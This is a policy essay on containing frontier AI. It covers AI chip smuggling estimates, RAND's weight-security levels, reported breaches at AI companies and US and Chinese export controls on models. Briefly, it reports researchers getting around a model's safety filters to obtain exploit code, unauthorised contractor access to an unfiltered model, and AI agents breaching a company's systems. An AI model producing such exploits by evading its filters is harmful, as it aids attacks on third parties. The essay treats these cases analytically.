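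The American government wants to deny chips to one country, whereas the Dutch and the British wanted to raise a price. Java's quinine makers profited from holding back supply, but Nvidia loses revenue on every chip it cannot sell to China. The government therefore has to police companies whose interests conflict with the policy, and some of them vet their own customers poorly. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that in October 2026 American officials pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers, and that in August Taiwan had indicted Nvidia employees over banned AI servers sent to China.

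Another drawback of concentration is that a third party can seize the bottleneck, as Japan did in 1942 when it captured the Allies' main sources of quinine and rubber. Advanced chips carry a similar risk because most of them come from Taiwan, which China claims.

### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), models two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, order servers in bulk and send some of them on to China. The estimate comes from running the calculation many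 times, each time drawing a random value from a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

They also found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' listed stock suggested a total of around 100,000 chips, though the researchers warned that these figures were probably unreliable. Some smugglers got shipments past customs by labelling them as tea or toys.

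Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many AI chips were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. The diversion estimate starts with the chips in indictments and news investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling gives a median of 530,000. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one probably sold, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

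An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had already extended the CNAS figure to 2025. In H100-equivalents, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

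The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale estimate borrows from the CNAS model. Two cases also account for almost nine tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all be in China. Epoch AI's biggest guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand chips, but nobody knows the number to within a factor of two.

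Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is hundreds of times what a ministry would need to run a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, so chip controls cannot stop China from using stolen weights, though they may limit how widely it can use them. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. That would put China's total at about 9 per cent of the world's, far less than its position in AI would suggest. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and none of these figures include those chips.

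Enforcement has since become stricter. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and companies in Southeast Asia. By 1 December, the Commerce Department had announced that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need a licence, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

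### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the controls have backfired. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before them and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. But by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, and Nvidia's sales did not recover. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the home market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators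 to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware.

Researchers at CNAS see smuggling as a sign that Chinese companies still want American chips. They found that only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own by early 2025, and whose training hardware was public, were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if a domestic chip worked as well. But both findings predate Huawei's recent gains, and smuggling may have fallen since.

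Huang is right that Nvidia has lost the market, but that is weak evidence about whether China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls. Chinese companies could supply 90 per cent of the market while the country remained short of chips. Their factories cannot buy the best foreign machines, which limits the quality and quantity of their chips. Nvidia also has an interest in selling to China. But Chinese chipmakers now have guaranteed customers, and they can use the income and experience to improve. The controls have probably reduced China's computing power so far while giving it a stronger chip industry for later. How much this matters depends on whether the next few years of AI development are the most important.

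Supply cutoffs did far more than high prices alone to produce substitutes for quinine and rubber, which offers some guidance on whether to ban chip sales completely or partially. German chemists developed synthetic antimalarials after a wartime blockade, and the United States built its synthetic rubber industry only after it lost access to Malayan rubber. Selling China somewhat older chips might therefore have kept its companies dependent on Nvidia and left Huawei with fewer customers, which is roughly Huang's argument. But American rubber buyers in the 1920s kept buying from British estates because no one stopped them, whereas Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its own ban on the chip in July 2025. Washington cannot keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing is willing to do without them.

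## How well frontier weights are guarded

Limits on chips restrict what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they don't prevent the theft. Much of the disagreement about containment is over whether a private company can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service. That depends partly on what the protection costs and who is willing to pay for it.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill, staffing, time and money, then worked out what a developer would need to stop each group. A developer reaches a security level if its defences would probably stop the matching group.

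| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states' agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
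| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale covers theft by any route, including bribery, burglary and hacking. Levels 1 and 2 require precautions that any well-run company takes, such as prompt software updates. At level 3, a developer must also prevent staff who use a model from copying it. RAND thinks this is practical because most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file.

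Levels 4 and 5 are much harder. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Isolation is awkward for a business that sells its models online, because the machines that answer customers need both the weights and an outside connection.

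The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's researchers included a route of attack if they found evidence that someone had used it, or if enough experts vouched for it. Their feasibility ratings are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. It therefore matters little whether a company is at level 3 or just below it. The difference between levels 3 and 5 matters much more, since attackers at level 5 have a thousand times the budget of those at level 3.

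### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

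Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the grade, because an outsider can see some of a company's weaknesses but may miss defences that the company has good reason to keep private.

But Anthropic had already conceded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using newly discovered software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop them, though it was investing heavily in becoming able to. The report covers weight security in an appendix on monitoring how Anthropic's own staff and systems use its models. A security reader's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that cyberattack has no chapter of its own, although it accounts for more of the changes in the document than anything else.

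Anthropic did not say that it would fail against state attacks that use tools defenders already know about, so its admission is narrower than the headlines suggest. But the term "sophisticated insiders" covers more people than it seems to. Anthropic's policy has defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, and these are the people best placed to copy the weights.

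Security at the leading companies has probably improved from a low base, but their models have also become far more useful to steal. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, had talked to insiders at several leading developers and judged the defences of some of them pitiful. The summary of an undated talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most developers between levels 2 and 3. If the Financial Times is right, the best-known ones are now near the top of that range.

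### What intruders have reached

The best-documented recent case involved contractors hired by Anthropic's suppliers. AI companies pay such contractors to rate and correct their models' answers, which then become training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a credential for models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, and it was running without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

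The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, describes what is probably the same incident, in which an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic began a limited release.

They could question the model and read its answers, but they didn't have its weights. Anthropic cut off their access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the company found out only through an outside tip. Two weeks of unnoticed access to the weights would be far more serious, because in that time a thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy a file the size of Kimi K3's weights almost a hundred times.

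Anthropic also admitted that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The correction is modest, but it shows that a company can assess its defences carefully and still miss a possible way in.

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and had found salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. Some customers' contact and account details were exposed, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed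 the rules for such tests.

The same month, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A recording device would be a poor way to steal weights, but it could pick up plans and research results.

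Breaking in may also now take fewer people. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Hacktron and Cathedral are both research outfits, and neither had close to the hundred specialists RAND expects a state to use in an ordinary operation.

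### Has a state stolen a leading model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. None had been confirmed by December 2025, and a year later the people who spoke to the Financial Times warned that one could happen but cited no actual case.

In both of the leaks that RAND had in mind in 2024, the developer had willingly shared the weights, and someone it trusted, or someone close to that person, leaked them. Neither leak involved a state. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models.

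The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A careful thief may go undetected. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and its government may not want to reveal what it knows. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, but the public didn't learn of it until 2024.

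Holders of plant monopolies could detect theft more easily than AI developers can. Stolen trees had to grow in a field, and their product eventually reached the market. A government using a stolen model for its own intelligence work or research would have no reason to sell anything.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

The 2023 intruder took information rather than weights, and RAND now treats protecting know-how as a separate problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve its models. It uses the same five groups of attackers and sets out five matching levels of protection. These add to protection for the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

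Techniques are valuable because they reduce the need for chips. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, which is a factor of eight over two years. A rival whose methods were two years behind could therefore steal the latest ones and get as much out of its chips as if it had eight times as many. China would gain less, since its companies have good methods of their own, but a country that has trouble buying chips has a particular reason to want better methods.

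RAND found 44 ways know-how could leak. The experts it consulted rated many of the routes that involve people as highly feasible for every group of attackers, including amateurs. An amateur has no realistic chance of stealing weights from a well-defended data centre, but can talk to an engineer at a conference. Employees also reveal information by accident, in casual conversation or in a presentation with slightly too much detail.

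Watching for large transfers may catch a theft of weights, but it does not help protect ideas that take a few sentences to explain or discoveries that models make. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished findings by AI companies threaten some of the encryption now in use. American authorities do not see the threat as immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). A spy who obtained those findings would not need the model that produced them.

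Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only what their own work requires. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on in a given year, deliberately or not. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63 per cent if 1,000 people know it, but 5 per cent if fifty do. The true rate is unknown, but telling fewer people reduces the risk in this way whenever the rate is low.

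### How the takers of plants got in

The crop histories support the view of RAND's experts, though the experts were thinking about modern companies. Hardly any of the collectors fought their way past a guard. Hasskarl bought his cinchona plants through a middleman, Spruce paid landowners for a season's use of their forest, and Fortune hired Chinese tea makers. Wickham left Brazil with an export licence. In Maluku, where the Dutch had warships, a disgruntled Dutchman and the people of Gebe and Halmahera led the French to saplings. The big exception is Britain, which took large numbers of spice trees from Ambon and Banda after occupying them.

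The guards were still useful, since the Dutch had left the French nothing to take on Maju. Strong defences push thieves towards people who already have access. A developer that improves its technical security should therefore expect thieves to approach its staff, contractors and suppliers more often.

AI companies appear to be guarding against spies and insiders. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and tented areas in its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta houses its most advanced AI researchers in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it had been targeted by "individuals seeking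 employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure people after they joined.

The crop monopolies also suggest that insiders who don't share in the profits are a greater risk. The Bolivian villagers who lived off cinchona bark guarded it fiercely, whereas Maluku's badly paid clove growers sold to the Dutch East India Company's competitors.

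By that reasoning, AI researchers who own a lot of company stock are fairly safe where money is the motive. The contractors who rate answers for a data-labelling firm, and who were behind the April incident, have no such stake. Staff at the outside data centres that run a company's models may not either. But shares would not protect against threats or grudges, or against somebody deceiving an honest person, as Ledger deceived Mamani.

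### The cost in speed and openness

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies could introduce the first two levels of protection for know-how quickly and with little disruption. The third requires formal rules on who may see which information, a programme to detect insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. They consider this level achievable for an ordinary company.

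The top two levels would change working conditions at a developer, with isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. A developer that adopted strict vetting could therefore lose some of the people it most needs.

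Researchers also work faster when they can see what other teams have tried. The Kina Bureau's ban on publishing weakened the cinchona research that had given Java its lead. An AI company that kept its teams from seeing one another's work might repeat that mistake, because fewer people would know enough to spot a rival's advantage or a colleague's error. Such secrecy would also make outside scrutiny harder. Anthropic can dismiss RAND's assessment because RAND had no inside access, but if assessors were given that access, more people would know the company's secrets.

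A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a company might hold back on security. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. If better security cuts the chance of a theft this year from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, it saves the company 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months of lead on average. But if it also slows research by 15 per cent, the company loses 1.8 months over the year and gains nothing overall. A company that expected its lead to grow, or its research to slow by less, would reach a different answer. The calculation also leaves out everyone else who would suffer if a hostile government or a criminal group had the model, and for them the security would be worth a much larger slowdown.

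### Who should pay

The Dutch East India Company was able to pay for its forts out of monopoly profits because nobody else had cloves to sell. An AI developer that raised its prices to cover security would lose customers to competitors that spent less on it. Competitors that publish their weights, such as Moonshot, have little need to spend money guarding them after release.

Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, thinks that AI companies could do far more and "should frankly be required to". A legal requirement would at least keep the leading American companies from losing ground to domestic rivals by being careful. Their present commitments are mostly voluntary. Anthropic (2026) uses its safety policy to decide what protection its models need, and describes the policy as a voluntary framework. New versions took effect in April, May and July 2026. Some of those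 changes may have been improvements, but a policy that a company can rewrite every couple of months is a weak guarantee of security that takes years to build.

A law could not demand level 5 straight away. The talk on model weights estimated that reaching it could take five years of research and development, and recommended a partnership between government and companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could fully meet the top levels without government help, and advise those that may need such protection to start planning buildings, vetting and supplier checks now. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise. Companies cannot buy these, so there is a good case for spending public money on them.

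The case for taxpayers covering the rest is weaker, because the developers own the weights and earn the revenue. In a reasonable split, the companies would pay for their buildings and hardware and accept the lost speed, while the government would contribute intelligence and vetting.

Companies also have a reason to be wary of government help. An agency that vets a developer's staff and sits in on its security planning will learn a great deal about its models, and will find it easier to tell the company who may use them. Anthropic had already experienced some such control under the licence order of June 2026.

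## Whether export bans work

The licence order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 was an export control. Export bans on plants have failed mainly because the seed had already left or because nobody could enforce the ban where the taker was. The Andean republics mostly had no ban when their cinchona left, and the American encryption controls covered software that foreigners could already write, so neither case shows what a timely law can do. Two later seed laws, on rubber and on grapes, are a better test.

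### The 1934 ban on exporting rubber plants

In May 1934 Britain, India, the Netherlands, France and Siam (now Thailand) signed the International Rubber Regulation Agreement. It set export quotas, restricted new planting, and obliged its members to prohibit the export of seeds, buds, twigs, roots or any other living part of a rubber tree that could be used to grow another. The trees on their own plantations descended largely from the seeds that Wickham had shipped out of Brazil in 1876, when Brazil had no such law.

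By then the species had been out of Brazil for fifty-eight years, and Firestone was already growing it in Liberia. But the members could still protect their best trees. Since the 1910s, planters in the Dutch East Indies had been grafting buds from high-yielding trees onto ordinary seedlings. The best of these grafted trees, known as clones, gave at least twice as much latex as unselected ones.

The ban came slightly too late to contain even the clones. Ford's company had shipped grafted trees from Asia to its Brazilian estate shortly before the agreement, and American companies held good clones in Liberia and the Philippines, which the agreement did not cover. When the United States started a rubber-growing programme in Latin America in 1940, it could get planting stock from those estates.

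Few groups have been better placed to enforce a plant ban than the members, who governed nearly all the land where the world's rubber grew and the ports that shipped it. But the ban's effect is unclear, because leaf blight did more than any law to stop Latin America from competing, and Japan conquered most of the protected plantations within eight years.

### Japan and the Shine Muscat grape

Shine Muscat is a large, sweet green grape that sells at luxury prices. Japan's national agricultural research organisation bred it and registered it in 2006. Nobody has established publicly how the vines reached China, but Japan's agriculture ministry estimated that growers there had planted about 53,000 hectares by 2020, roughly thirty times the area in Japan.

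The ministry put Japan's loss at more than 10 billion yen a year by applying a 3 per cent licence fee to the Chinese growers' sales, which implies sales of over 330 billion yen. The estimate assumes that the growers would have planted as many vines if they had to pay the fee. It also leaves out any sales that Japanese exporters lost to cheaper Chinese grapes in other Asian markets, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

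Japan's parliament changed the seed law in December 2020. Before the change, anyone who legally bought a registered vine could take it to many other countries. Since April 2021, breeders have been able to name the countries to which buyers may take a variety, and taking it anywhere else is a crime. A person can get up to ten years in prison or a fine of 10 million yen, and a company can be fined up to 300 million yen.

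The law can protect new grape varieties, but it cannot recover Shine Muscat, which is already grown in China. Japan's best chance of collecting fees there was to register the variety in China, and international rules gave vine breeders six years from the first sale to apply. The research organisation missed the deadline, so Chinese growers could plant the grape without breaking Chinese law. Once a plant has left the country, its breeder depends on the courts of the country where it is growing. An American developer whose weights ended up with a Chinese government agency could expect little help from Chinese courts.

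### The January 2025 rule on weights

The first American control on model weights was better timed than either seed law, because no theft of a leading closed model was publicly known. The Biden administration issued it in its last days as part of a larger rule on chips, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to pass that threshold.

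Published weights were exempt, as were those of closed models weaker than the best published model. A company needed a licence to send any other weights abroad. The terms were easier for eighteen close allies, and there was almost no chance of approval for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

The rule could restrain only developers, since thieves would ignore it. It was still somewhat useful because a developer might want to run its model in a foreign data centre where the weights would be easier to steal. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as training methods improve. If they kept improving at the pace they did up to 2023, a developer in January 2027 could match a model that had barely crossed the threshold two years earlier with an eighth of the computing, and the rule would not cover the new model.

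Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the Commerce Department had only said it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department has not replaced it, so there is no evidence of how well a control on weights would have worked.

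### The June 2026 directive

The administration kept the legal powers behind the rule and used them thirteen months later. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests, including requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work.

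At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company gave either model to any foreign person, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

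The order applied to everyone except American citizens and permanent residents, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they used the models, so it switched them off for everyone. A user could open an account with little more than an email address, and anyone can hide their location with a virtual private network. Many people also reach the models through their employer's software or through automated agents, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. In those cases, Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee made it.

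The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

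Anthropic thought the finding was minor. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the claim. The government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order, like Japan's seed law, was meant to contain something that had already spread, in this case to a Chinese company among others.

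The case for controlling Mythos 5 was stronger. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its public version relied on filters that the company admitted would sometimes fail. *Redeploying Fable 5* called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to tricks for getting around filters.

On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than a hundred according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026)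 reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

While the models were off, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship. If it collects that information, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and the government would face less political backlash at home for issuing one.

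### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would join an existing catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate and alter malicious code, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above that threshold.

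China's commerce ministry applies its export controls when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, a spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not to answer the same customer's questions through an app, a website or a programming interface.

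The exemptions are generous. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, and a company that wants to publish a model's weights would get automatic approval more or less on filing the form. Moonshot could therefore publish a successor to Kimi K3 for anyone to download, but would need a full licence to install an unpublished one for a single foreign bank. China gains commercially because its published models win users abroad. The government also gets advance notice of each release and could end automatic approval.

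China may want to limit foreign access to its best models. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment on the draft list until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies, including deals that would give a foreign owner control of them, according to the official announcement.

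### Controlling a file, a running model and what people know

The American and Chinese measures cover different things:

| Measure | Sending weights abroad | Letting foreigners use the model online | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence, with easier terms for allies | Not covered | Exempt |
| US directive, June 2026 | Licence | Licence | Neither model was published |
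| China's draft, October 2026 | Licence for restricted models | Not covered | Exempt once public; automatic approval for new releases |

Weights are the easiest of these to fit into export law because they are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A control on weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's customers, because the weights never left the machines Anthropic used to run the model. It would have affected the foreign employees who worked with the weights, possibly including some of those needed to fix the filters.

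It is less clear that export law covers online access. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department had none. One of the two provisions the directive cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the directive covered every foreigner in the world. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June.

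Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's likely argument that access to a model amounts to an export because of the risk of distillation. It compares access to a model with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the version that computers run does not, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. On that precedent, the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers is not enough to make every answer an export.

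Access is nevertheless the easiest of the three to cut off. Within hours, Anthropic stopped hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5, whereas Japan cannot recall its smuggled vines. Cutting off only some users is harder. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that even a perfect nationality check would not stop an American from passing a model's answer to a friend abroad.

Knowledge is the hardest export to control. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Explaining a secret training method to a foreign colleague could count if the method were a controlled technology. Robert Fortune's Chinese tea makers show why a government might want such a rule, since they took their skills to India. But a strict rule, like strict security vetting, would deprive American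 AI companies of foreign researchers they need.

A model can also generate controlled knowledge that none of its developer's staff have. In tests described in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of weapon. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check the information, so the tests are stronger evidence of a legal problem than of a military one. The developer would probably count as the exporter, and it could not tell whether an answer needed a licence without knowing who was reading it and whether the information was already public.

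### What a ban adds

Stealing weights is already a crime, so prosecutors can charge thieves without an export ban. In 2024, for example, the United States charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under trade secrets law with taking files on the company's AI systems. An export ban mainly adds control over transfers that the holder agrees to. Without one, a developer could legally sell its weights to a foreign government or store them in a country with poor security.

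A ban also lets officials act before a transfer is complete. In 1860 one clause in Peru's trade regulations would have kept Markham's cinchona plants at the port. Model weights do not have to pass through a port, but data centre contracts, company takeovers and licensing deals take weeks and leave paperwork, so China's registration scheme concentrates on them.

The threat of punishment deters people who have something to lose. A Japanese nursery that faces a fine of 300 million yen and a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught would lose 15 million yen on average by smuggling vines, probably more than it would make from a bundle of cuttings. An AI developer, a cloud company or an engineer with a house in California also has good reason to be careful. A foreign intelligence officer who never visits the United States has almost no chance of being punished, but the law can still make it harder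 for the officer to recruit helpers. This matters because most of the plant collectors depended on local help.

Controls on access work differently, and supporters have a reasonable argument for them too. Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that export law has always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing it is meant to govern. If a model can help a stranger break into a power company, it matters little to the victim whether the attacker has the weights or an account. The order also brought results within eighteen days. Anthropic improved its filter and promised officials earlier access to future models. OpenAI limited the release of its next model to approved partners at the government's request, without an order.

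### What allies do after a cut-off

The main argument against such orders is that they discourage other countries from depending on American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Some members of the European Parliament called the American power a "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the order to a wider push for home-grown AI, including a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others to design a fully British frontier model.

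Most of these projects were probably under way already. The British and European plans appeared within weeks of the order, too soon for it to have prompted them, and Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. The order more likely helped the projects' supporters win arguments over funding. The projects may not produce anything competitive, because few countries can pay for training at the frontier.

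Concessions may not stop this kind of spending once it has begun. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but Europe still built its own satellite system, and the European, Russian and Chinese alternatives together cost tens of billions of dollars. The restoration of Fable 5 on 1 July may similarly do little to reassure allies, since the department can reimpose the controls.

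A country that cannot afford its own frontier model can switch to an open-weight one, and the best of those are Chinese. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers were already turning to less erratic suppliers. That would work against a policy meant to preserve an American lead. China's draft controls make access to its future models less certain than it seemed, but neither government can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded.

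How much an export ban damages trust depends largely on what it covers. Few allies need a copy of Fable 5's weights, so a ban on sending them abroad would lose American companies little business and give foreign ministries little reason to look for other suppliers. A sudden ban on using the model affects every foreign customer at once. Washington could reduce the damage by publishing its criteria and exempting allies in advance. The January 2025 rule exempted eighteen allies, but friendly countries left off the list still complained.

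## Whether the product gives away the source

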